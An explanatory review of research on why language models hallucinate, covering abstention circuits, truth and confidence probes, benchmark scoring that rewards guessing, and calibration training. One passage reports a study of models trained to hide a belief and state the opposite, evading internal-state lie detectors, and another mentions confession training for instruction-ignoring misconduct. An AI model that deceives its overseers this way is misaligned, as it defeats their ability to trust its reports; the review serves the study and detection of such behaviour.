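*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) suggests almost the opposite order of events from the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers studied ten chat models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters. They compared two scores that each model computes just before the first token of its reply, one for the most likely token that could begin an answer and one for the most likely token that could begin a refusal. They then traced which parts of the network contributed to the difference. Parts that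 favored abstention tended to act in later layers than parts that favored answering, and were often too weak to change the outcome.

The difference in scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models had relevant information. They still preferred to answer about 30% of the unanswerable questions. Amplifying the parts that favored abstention lowered this share to about 20%, but raised the share of answerable questions that the models declined from 32% to 41.5%. A small classifier that read the activity of the relevant parts made the right choice in 81% of cases, compared with 69% for the models' own preferences.

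The two accounts may both be right, because the models had different post-training and the questions differed in kind. Many of Nguyen and colleagues' questions had no definite answer or came with a passage that didn't contain the answer. A model may handle those differently from a question about an obscure person. If both accounts are right, declining by default is a property of Claude 3.5 Haiku and perhaps some other models, not of language models in general.

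### Evidence from larger models

Most of this research used open models much smaller than current commercial chatbots, because steering requires access to a model's internal state. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their analysis on models with 27 billion and 35 billion parameters, and a classifier of the same kind improved decisions by an average of 6.3 percentage points.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) studies how a model produces a confidence rating after it has answered. Steering the internal state at a token next to the answer raised or lowered the rating, most strongly at layers 21 to 25 of a network with about 60 layers. Steering at the first token of the answer did not have this effect. The researchers conclude that the model stores an estimate of its confidence around the end of its answer and retrieves it when it states a rating. They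 also found that this estimate reflects more than the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The ratings are often too high, but these results suggest that they are based on information in the model's internal state.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) extends the question to how models act on their confidence. It covers GPT-4o, a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model and Gemma 3 27B, with steering experiments on Gemma. Outside researchers can test whether GPT-4o's confidence predicts when it declines to answer, but they cannot change a feature inside the model to see whether its answers change, because OpenAI does not give them access to its internal state.

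## Where the internal signals fail

A language model's internal state can look much the same when it gives a false answer as when it gives a correct one. Such errors support a narrower version of the common explanation, in which a model can detect that a name is unfamiliar but not that a statement is false. A model can also give a false answer to a question it answers correctly when the prompt is worded differently. Missing knowledge did not cause these errors, so they count against the explanation.

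### False answers that resemble correct recall

Barack Obama's name appears near "Chicago" in a great deal of text, so a model that has to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" may answer Chicago instead of Honolulu. The same model might say that Brenda Johnston, a person it has learned nothing about, was born in Portland. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, use these examples to argue that false answers can come from different processes. They call the Chicago answer an associated hallucination, because it rests on a strong link that the model learned between Obama and the city. The Portland answer is an unassociated hallucination, with no such link behind it. (The paper's example of a correct answer based on the same link, that Obama studied in Chicago, is itself wrong. He taught there.)

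To sort real errors this way, the researchers gave 12,293 unfinished statements about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They then reran the models with attention to the person's name blocked, so that information about the person could not reach the point where the model predicts the answer. They counted an error as associated, meaning that it depended heavily on the name, if blocking changed the model's probabilities more than it did for the average correct answer. By this standard, 16% of Llama's errors and 14% of Mistral's were associated.

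The share was higher for well-known people. Among the people with the fewest Wikipedia page views, associated hallucinations made up 1% of Llama's answers. Among those with the most, they made up 14% and unassociated hallucinations made up 34%, so nearly three in ten errors about these people were associated. Chatbot users probably ask about well-known people more often than obscure ones, so the share in everyday use could be higher than 16%.

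A hallucination can depend on a person's name even if the model hasn't learned a false link. For example, the model might guess that Brenda Johnston's father was also called Johnston. But such guesses should be at least as common for obscure people, for whom associated hallucinations were rare, so they probably explain few of the cases.

The table shows what Cheang and colleagues found inside Llama.

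| Measurement | Correct answers | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the internal state at the name, relative to correct answers | 1 | close to 1 | about 0.95 in the middle layers |
| Similarity of internal states for different statements, at layer 25 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Spread of probability over possible answers | narrow | narrow | wide |

A similarity of 1 means that the internal states point in exactly the same direction, and 0 means that they are unrelated. When Llama has little information about the people in two statements, the states remain similar, probably because they mostly reflect shared wording such as "The name of the father of". In correct answers and associated hallucinations, however, the model adds information specific to each person.

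The sorting method partly guarantees this similarity, since the researchers classified hallucinations as associated because they depended on the name. It doesn't guarantee the difference in size at the name itself, because the model doesn't use the attention they blocked to compute it.

Cheang and colleagues then tested how well several methods could tell each kind of error from correct answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama.

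| Method | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the internal state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the internal state at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Page views detected unassociated hallucinations almost as well as the probes did, without any measurement of the model. Much of the probes' success may therefore come from detecting how familiar the person is. The results also suggest that an average AUROC can mislead, because it may combine good detection of guesses about obscure subjects with poor detection of other errors. Still, the AUROC of 0.69 for associated errors is clearly above chance, so Llama's internal state contains some information about them that the answer's probability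 does not.

Training the model to decline had the same problem. The researchers trained Llama on 1,000 unassociated hallucinations, each paired with a refusal, and 1,000 unchanged correct answers. On new statements, it declined 82% of those that had produced unassociated hallucinations. It declined only 28% of those that had produced associated hallucinations, where a learned link had led to the error, about the same as the 29.5% it declined among those it had previously completed correctly. Training on associated hallucinations instead raised the refusal rate for new associated hallucinations only to 33%.

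The study covers two fairly small models and four kinds of personal fact, so the 16% figure may not hold for other models or facts. The similarity to correct recall is harder to dismiss, because it appeared in both models and in several measurements.

### Probes for truth on new kinds of statement

A model might have a more general signal of truth alongside its signals of familiarity. Researchers have looked for one by giving models statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is the capital of Germany" and training a probe to separate the true from the false. A probe that detected truth itself should keep working when the topic or the form of the sentence changes.

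Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, examined two early published probing methods and found that they failed to generalize "in very basic ways". For example, probes trained on ordinary statements could not classify the same statements with "not" added. The model was LLaMA 30b, according to a summary of the work, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) traces this failure to particular layers. Probes trained on simple facts were almost perfect from layer 4 onward. On the negated versions, however, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, so they separated true from false very well but with the labels reversed. One possible reason is that the early layers encode the association between "Paris" and "France", which is also present in "Paris is not the capital of France". The problem disappeared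 in the middle layers.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion and suggests that success on negated statements depends more on the model than on the probe. It tested Llama models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters but set a low standard for success, counting any AUROC above 0.5.

Changing the task is a harder test for a probe than adding "not" to a statement. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), probes worked across three sets of general factual questions but mostly failed on other tasks, and most pairs of probes relied on nearly unrelated directions in the internal state. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2025), Orgad and colleagues similarly found that probes detected a model's own errors well on the kind of data they were trained on but did not generalize to other datasets, which suggests that models encode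 truthfulness in several ways.

Training probes on more varied data can help. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) covers several kinds of true and false statement in Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on any one of five kinds worked on the other four but missed sycophantic lies, in which a model says what the user wants to hear. A single probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one. The larger model therefore seems to have some signal common to all these kinds, even though a probe trained on only one may not find it.

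The shared signal may not be truth. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), probes trained on plain text still worked when the statements appeared in a chat format, with AUROCs of 0.92 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 for Qwen 3 8B. But the researchers acknowledge that the probes may track how likely or coherent a statement is. If so, they could classify a popular myth as true.

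Internal signals can also fail to reveal lies. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 open models that had been given reasons to lie, and all four worked better on more capable models. It then tested them on 13 models trained to hold a hidden belief and state the opposite. The detectors based on internal states or token probabilities became much less accurate, and only the detector that read the models' written reasoning still worked well. A lying model contains something that conflicts with its answer, so lies should, if anything, be easier to detect than hallucinations.

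In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to follow its answers with an honest report of any misconduct, such as ignoring an instruction. The training did not carry over to hallucinations. One plausible reason is that a model can check whether it followed an instruction by rereading the text, but it can't confess to giving a false birthday without some sign that the date is wrong.

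This evidence best supports a refined version of the explanation, in which models register unfamiliarity but not falsehood. If Marcus is right about Harry Shearer, the biography's claim that he is British is the kind of error a model would fail to notice, because the name was familiar and strongly linked to "British". The refined version does not account for the three birthdays DeepSeek gave for Adam Kalai, because a model with no stored date should have shown signs of uncertainty. It may also be too strong for larger models, since a probe worked on every kind of statement in Llama 3.3 70B.

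### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) looked for errors that missing knowledge could not explain. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters trivia questions and real search queries. Each model answered every question six times, once by greedy decoding and five times by random sampling. The researchers treated the answer as known if the model was right all six times and as unknown if it was never right. They left out the few questions with mixed results.

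They then asked the known questions again with different prompts. Some invited mistakes, for instance by including three other questions with false answers. Others told the model to be entirely factual and precise. Given such an instruction, Gemma 2 9B changed its term for a solid with five flat faces from "pentahedron" to "pentagon", and Llama 3.1 8B changed the national animal of Greenland from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. The new prompt also contained one solved example instead of three, so the instruction may not have caused these changes.

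The models got 11% to 24% of the known questions wrong after seeing false answers, and 4% to 14% with the milder prompts. The researchers also tried to correct the errors by adding an instruction to be factual regardless of any problems in the text. This corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors on known questions, depending on the model and prompt, but at most about 3% of those on unknown ones. The instruction added no facts, so it could help only where the model already had the answer or could guess it.

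*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) repeated the work with prompts closer to ordinary requests. The models wrongly answered 4% to 11% of the questions whose answers they knew. By the paper's counts, these errors make up about 4% to 10% of all errors, and nearly all the others were on questions the models had failed in all six attempts. Ignorance therefore remains the main cause of error for these models and questions.

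To check that they had sorted the questions correctly, the researchers steered each model with the average difference between its internal states for correct and wrong answers. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known trivia questions and 5% to 7% on unknown ones. The corrections on unknown questions could reflect lucky guesses, or facts the model had stored but never produced in its six attempts.

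The three models that Simhi and colleagues tested mostly failed on different questions. On questions that two models both knew, their errors overlapped very little. A hard question or a mistake in the answer key could also make a model seem to err despite knowing the answer, but such problems should affect all models alike, so they probably don't explain most of these errors.

Some of these errors came with high certainty even though the model could produce the right answer. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), by some of the same researchers, had already described such errors, and *HACK* measures how common they are. For each model, the researchers chose the level of certainty that best separated right answers from wrong ones, and counted the errors above it. Between 9% and 43% of errors on known questions were highly certain, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty.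 Errors on known questions were at most about a tenth of all errors, so highly certain errors of this kind were probably under 5% of all errors in these tests.

That is a small share, but the errors don't look random. A highly certain error under one wording of the prompt was more likely than other errors to recur under another wording. The problem also persisted in a larger model, with Gemma 2 27B about as certain of its errors as the 9B version, or slightly more so. Instruction tuning made the problem worse. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 50%, while about a fifth of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 90%.

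Methods that make a model abstain when its certainty is low naturally did poorly on these errors, but a probe on the internal state caught them almost as well as it caught other errors. Two features of the test in *HACK* may reconcile this with the results of Cheang and colleagues. The probe read the internal state at the end of the answer, so it could pick up signs that appeared only after the model had made its choice. The model also had the right answer stored for these questions, and a stored answer may leave a trace that a learned false association does not.

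### Right answers partway through the computation

Researchers can sometimes detect the right answer in a model's internal state while the model is producing a wrong one. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 500 factual questions. They looked at the middle layers just before each model chose the first token of its answer.

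The researchers used three methods to read these layers. The simplest, called the logit lens, converts an internal state from partway through the network into token scores, as if the network had ended there. The second does the same after correcting for differences between earlier and later layers, and the third is a trained probe. With each method, they checked whether the first token of the right answer scored higher than the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same kind of question. For a question about a birthplace, for example, the alternatives would be other people's birthplaces.

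The right answer passed this test in 23% to 42% of errors with the logit lens, 33% to 43% with the corrected version and 27% to 31% with the trained probe. With eight alternatives, it would pass about 11% of the time by chance, and it passed 10% to 15% of the time with a control probe trained on random labels. The right answer was thus detectable more often than expected by chance. But the methods often disagreed about which errors these were, and all three agreed on only 10% to 16%. Model size made no clear difference.

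Next, the researchers edited the final internal state so that it supported the right first token as strongly as it usually does in a correct answer. The models then produced the right first token in 83% to 92% of errors, while random changes of the same size had almost no effect. Because the edit itself supplies the right token, this doesn't prove that the answer was nearly there. The edit worked slightly less well on errors where the answer had been detectable than on errors in general. When the models went on to finish their answers, only 31% to 38% of the full answers were right.

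A comparison between prompts is more informative. For 18 to 45 of the 500 questions, depending on the model, one way of laying out the prompt gave the right answer and another did not. When Ruscio and Thompson copied the internal state from the successful run into the later layers of the failed one, the right first token came out in 56% to 89% of cases. Copying from a successful run on a different question worked in at most 12%. The successful prompt had evidently led the model to compute something specific to that fact, even though neither prompt contained it. (An earlier version of the paper had a coding error that distorted several results, and the researchers have withdrawn its conclusion that models fall into two distinct groups.)

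Yeom and colleagues instead looked for the right answer at the end of the computation, in the probabilities of the first token. As models grew, a larger share of their errors had at least 20% of the probability on tokens that could begin the right answer. Out of 3,000 questions, the smallest instruction-tuned Llama model made 2,559 errors, including 401 of this kind. The 70-billion-parameter model made 1,659 errors, including 780 of this kind. Part of the rise in share came from a drop in other errors, which fell by more than half, from 2,158 to 879. But the number of errors with substantial probability on the right first tokens also nearly doubled.

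Some of the new errors may not involve the right answer, however, because a wrong answer can start with the same token. In the largest instruction-tuned models, about four-fifths of the answers that began acceptably and then went wrong shared their first two tokens with a right answer, and the models' uncertainty about the second token was low.

Yeom and colleagues also compared cases where a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters chose a wrong first token with cases where it answered correctly. In every case, the right first tokens together had at least 20% of the probability. The most likely of them averaged 26% when the model chose wrongly and 78% when it answered correctly. The researchers conclude that these errors come from how the probability is divided, not from the absence of the right answer. But the model starts correctly only when a right token is the most likely of all, so some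 of the difference between the averages follows from how they chose the cases.

### Whether the model "knew"

The number of errors models make despite having stored the answer depends heavily on what counts as having it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguish storing a fact from being able to recall it. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

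In the paper's terms, a model "encodes" a fact if it usually gives the right answer after reading the part of the Wikipedia article that comes before the fact. That passage doesn't contain the answer. A model "knows" the fact only if it also usually answers four questions correctly without the passage. Two ask about the fact in its original direction ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two ask about it in reverse ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?").

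The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall about 26% to 34% when they answered directly. When they could reason before answering, that share fell to 11% or 12%. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that models had failed to recall, but only 5% to 20% of the others, which suggests that it mostly helped them recall facts they had already stored.

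The gap between encoding a fact and recalling it is widest for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-read Wikipedia articles and 99.5% of those from the most-read. Of the facts it encoded, it could directly recall 63% from the least-read articles and 85% from the most-read. Missing knowledge may therefore cause fewer of the errors on obscure subjects than it appears to. But even an obscure Wikipedia article is prominent compared with a single obituary, so we can infer little from these results about errors on private people's birthdays.

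The table compares how the four studies decide that a model has an answer.

| Study | Evidence that the model has the answer | Share of errors | Effect of model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simhi and colleagues, *HACK* | Right in six out of six attempts with another prompt | About 4% to 10% | Share not compared; similar certainty at 9 and 27 billion parameters |
| Ruscio and Thompson | Right first token detectable by a trained probe in the middle layers | 27% to 31%, against 10% to 15% for the control | No clear trend |
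| Yeom and colleagues | At least 20% of the probability on possible first tokens | 16% to 47% | Rises with size |
| Calderon and colleagues | Usually right after the original Wikipedia passage | Over 70% for GPT-5.2, with reasoning | Higher in stronger models |

These percentages measure different things. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as an error if a model fails any of four questions, including the reversed ones, while Simhi and colleagues count single wrong answers. The models also differ greatly. A small model lacks many facts, so most of its errors come from ignorance. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model did not encode fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. As models encode more facts, failures of recall make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

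"The model knew" is a reasonable description when a model gives the right answer six times in a row and then misses it after a small change in the prompt. Calderon and colleagues compare this to the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a person can't recall a name they know, but a reminder that doesn't contain the name can bring it back. The description fits less well when the model gives the right answer only after seeing about a hundred words of the original article. The model has stored something, but the fact may be tied so closely to that passage that no ordinary question would bring it out.

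The phrase is misleading when the only evidence is a share of the probability. Suppose a model gives five possible composers of a piece a 20% probability each. It would meet Yeom and colleagues' standard, but a person in the same position would say they didn't know. Changing the decoding method might produce the right name, but it would produce each of the wrong ones just as often. A researcher can tell that one of the five is right only by already knowing the answer.

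The same problem affects readings of the middle layers. Ruscio and Thompson therefore say that an answer is "decodable" by a particular method, not that the model knows it, and they warn against treating the result as a belief. Their methods look for a token the researchers chose in advance. To use the information, the model's later layers would have to pick out that token without having it specified beforehand.

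Even the clearest cases of stored knowledge refute only part of the common explanation. When Llama answers "Arctic fox" after correctly answering "polar bear" six times, the error doesn't come from a gap in what it learned. But storing the right answer is different from detecting that the current answer conflicts with it. The probe in *HACK* shows that the internal state contains some trace of such errors. It doesn't show that anything in the model uses that trace, and the trace didn't prevent these errors.

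## Why models guess instead of saying "I don't know"

A language model can have information about its own uncertainty and still answer confidently, because its training determines how uncertain it must be before it declines to answer. This threshold varies widely between models. On a test that tells models to answer only when confident, of the questions each model failed to get right, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gave wrong answers to 59% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 4%. So it can't be true of language models in general that they handle known and unknown questions in the same way and in the same tone.

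### When a wrong answer costs nothing

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday would then earn 1/365 of a point on average. Over 10,000 such questions, a model that always guessed would gain about 27 points and state about 9,973 false birthdays.

Kalai and colleagues prove a general version of this. Whatever a test-taker believes about the right answer, abstaining never gives the highest expected score, because it always scores zero and at least one possible answer must have some chance of being right.

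The argument applies equally to a model that can measure its own uncertainty perfectly. Even if the model internally estimated its chance of guessing a birthday correctly at exactly 1 in 365, naming a date would still score higher on average than declining to answer. A confident false birthday is therefore weak evidence that the model had no internal signal of its uncertainty.

Test scores shape models because developers use them to choose training data, designs and methods. OpenAI's published guidelines rank a wrong answer as worse than no answer, but tests that measure only accuracy score them the same. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests do not directly cause hallucinations. They also did not train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules, so the size of the rules' effect on hallucinations is unknown.

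### How a penalty changes the best choice

A test can discourage guessing by subtracting points for errors. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is right and *L* the penalty for a wrong one. The expected score for answering is:

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

Abstaining scores zero, so answering is better when this expression is positive. Rearranging gives *p*(1 + *L*) > *L*, or:

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

With a penalty of 1, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. The table shows the expected score for answering in each case.

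| Chance of being right | No penalty | *L* = 1 | *L* = 3 | *L* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A test can set the same thresholds by giving partial credit for abstaining and nothing for errors. Credit of 0.75 for "I don't know" has the same effect as a penalty of 3.

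No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of an elevator. They propose an open rubric, in which the question states how answers will be scored. A model could then guess when the penalty for an error is small and decline to answer when it is large.

### How common tests treat "I don't know"

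Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests that appear on four influential leaderboards and found that nine give essentially no credit for saying "I don't know." The exception, WildBench, grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale and gives a little credit. Under its instructions, a reply that does not help the user gets 3 or 4 points, and a fair reply that may contain hallucinations gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

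Several of the ten tests cover mathematics, programming or following instructions, where abstention matters less than in factual recall. But SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, has the same problem. The table shows how two small OpenAI models did on it, first with no mention of scoring and then with instructions to make a best guess if unsure.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
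|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without instructions, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. Earlier figures from OpenAI's summary by Kalai and colleagues differ somewhat but have the same pattern. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate.

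These results also suggest that GPT-5-mini could to some extent detect which questions it would get wrong, since those evidently made up most of the questions it declined. The instruction to guess raised the share of questions it answered by about 62 percentage points, but raised the share it got right by only 6. Assuming that its other answers stayed the same, only about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave when it was free to decline. If it had declined questions at random, the two percentages would have been about equal.

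### Telling four models the score

The same researchers tested four larger models on SimpleQA in February 2026: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They compared the models' ordinary answers with those produced by a simple method for reducing hallucination, in which the model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and declines to answer if they don't.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Same, with agreement check | Score at *L* = 1, scoring stated | Same, with agreement check |
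|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy because some of the answers it removed were right, so a developer who judged it by accuracy alone would reject it. When the scoring was stated, the check helped every model at every penalty, including a penalty of zero, where the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of declining.

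Just telling the models about the scoring also raised their scores. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's ordinary answers scored 0.05 when the question did not mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did. Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22. The added sentences contained no facts about the questions, so these models must already have had some information about which answers were doubtful.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest accuracy, partly because it often declined to answer. Its scores imply that it declined about a third of the questions when the prompt didn't mention scoring. When it was told to guess, its accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46.

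However, the models did not become cautious enough. Without the agreement check, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so always replying "I don't know" would have scored higher. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that more than a quarter of a model's answers were wrong, even though the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. At a penalty of 9, it means that more than a tenth were wrong.

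A model that accurately estimated its chance of answering each question correctly could avoid a negative score by following the threshold rule. These models must therefore have overestimated their chances, failed to act on their estimates, or both. The experiment doesn't show which. Kalai and colleagues also note that ordinary users rarely say how sure they want a chatbot to be, so a test with stated scoring rules is less realistic than one without them.

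### Large gaps between current models

The 59% and 4% results come from AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. The original version, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe in *AA-Omniscience*, has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory, without web search. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident and says that abstaining is better than being wrong.

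Another language model then grades each answer. For one question about the energy content of coal coke, the right answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 counts as partially correct, 28.0 as incorrect, and "I'm not certain" as not attempted. The hallucination rate is:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The formula leaves out right answers, so a rate of 59% means that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time and otherwise declined or came close. It doesn't mean that 59% of all the model's answers were wrong.

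Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the 59% rate for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for its cheaper sibling GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives late-October rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The Chinese news site Huxiu also reported Carbon's 11% in *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) and noted that it was up from 4% for Argon.

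All these models generate text by predicting tokens, so token prediction alone cannot explain why their rates differ so much. The differences probably come from how developers trained the models after pretraining, but outsiders can rarely check. Google, for example, did not disclose its training methods for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro.

The same model can behave differently at different settings. Current results in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* put Gemini 4 Carbon at 4% with medium effort, compared with the 11% reported for high effort. More reasoning may have led the model to answer questions it would otherwise have declined. Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which longer reasoning increased hallucination or made models worse at abstaining, and they blame training that rewards finishing with an answer.

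*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) asked 14 models about invented things, events after their training, obscure facts, and details missing from a supplied document. It combined measures of restraint and calibration into a score between 0 and 1. The scores also varied widely, from 0.31 to 0.81, although nearly all the models did very well on a separate check of whether they could find information in a document. But a model that declined every question would get full marks for restraint, so the test doesn't measure how often cautious models decline questions they could have answered correctly.

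### Whether caution costs right answers

A model could easily achieve a low hallucination rate by declining nearly every question, so the table shows the rate alongside the shares of questions each model got right and wrong. The shares of wrong answers and some of the hallucination rates are calculated from the other published figures. Claude Fable 5.2's results come from version 1.1 of the test, which dropped questions that had become too easy, and the other models' results come from the original version.

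| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 81% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 31% | 49% | 46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 22% | 26% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 39% | 88% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 49% | 29% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 13% |

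The most useful comparison is between Google's two models. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro*, a news report from DeepLearning.AI, gives the 88% rate for Gemini 3 Pro. In results from Artificial Analysis, its successor's share of right answers was only 1 percentage point lower, and its net score of 33 implies that its share of wrong answers was about 17 points lower. If the successor had also learned more facts, those gains could hide a larger loss of accuracy from caution. Still, the comparison shows that a developer can release a much more cautious model with almost no visible loss of accuracy.

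Yona and colleagues argue that most progress on factual questions has come from teaching models more facts, rather than making them better at recognizing what they don't know. The Gemini results do not quite contradict this, because Google may have made the model act more often on a signal it already had without improving the signal.

The table also shows why the hallucination rate can mislead. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate is less than half of Fable's, but 58% of its answers were wrong, compared with 13% of Fable's. Haiku had learned far fewer facts, so there were many more questions it could get wrong. Learning more facts can even raise a model's rate, if it gives confident wrong answers to the questions it still misses.

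It is less clear how much accuracy the latest Gemini models lose by being cautious. Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on AA-Omniscience when it came out in October, which would have been very difficult if it had declined questions regardless of whether it knew the answers. But GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have since achieved higher accuracy. Three settings of Fable hold the top net scores, the lowest of which is 64. Carbon's net score can therefore be no higher than 64, which means its accuracy at high effort is at most about 68%, at least 11 points below Fable's best. Some of that gap may be due to caution and some to knowing fewer facts.

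Which model is better depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose Carbon got 65% of the questions right. With a hallucination rate of 11%, it would get about 4% wrong. It would score 61 to Fable's 67 if the penalty for each wrong answer were 1, and about 53 to Fable's 43 if the penalty were 3.

Artificial Analysis now includes AA-Omniscience as one of the nine tests in its main model ranking. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) credits that model's improved position partly to fewer hallucinations, so caution can now raise a model's overall score. But the incentive is limited, since GPT-6.2 Astra took second place in the same ranking despite a 59% hallucination rate. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding separate hallucination tests is not enough, and that the main accuracy-based tests should reward models for admitting uncertainty.

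### Training a model to report its confidence

Developers can apply the threshold rule during training by rewarding right answers, penalizing wrong ones and giving zero for abstentions. They can also train a model to state a confidence level. A standard way to score such a statement is the squared difference between the stated confidence *q* and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is *p*, the average penalty is:

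*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term does not depend on *q*, so the penalty is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true chance. If a kind of answer is right 30% of the time, the average penalty is 0.57 for stating 90% confidence and 0.21 for stating 30%.

A reward for calibrated confidence must also favor right answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could give a wrong answer every time, state 0% confidence, and be perfectly calibrated. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* avoids stated percentages by rewarding consistency in right answers.

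Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained small open models to say whether they knew an answer. They asked each trivia question in one prompt and asked in a separate prompt whether the model knew the answer. The rewards were:

- 2 points for a right answer and "yes"
- 1 point for a right answer and "no"
- 1 point for a wrong answer and "no"
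- 0 points for a wrong answer and "yes"

Under this scheme, a model gains nothing by deliberately giving a wrong answer and then admitting ignorance. The training method, an evolution strategy, makes many slightly altered copies of a model, scores each one, and moves the model's parameters toward those of the copies that scored best.

The researchers measured the result with *d*′, a statistic from psychology:

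*d*′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often the model outputs "yes" for questions it gets right, and the false alarm rate is how often it does so for questions it gets wrong. Φ⁻¹ converts each rate into a position on a normal curve. A model that outputs "yes" equally often in both cases scores 0, and a score of about 1 is moderate.

| Model | *d*′ before training | *d*′ after training | Wrong answers among "yes" replies, before and after |
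|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 | 54% → 36% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 | 54% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 | 33% → 27% |
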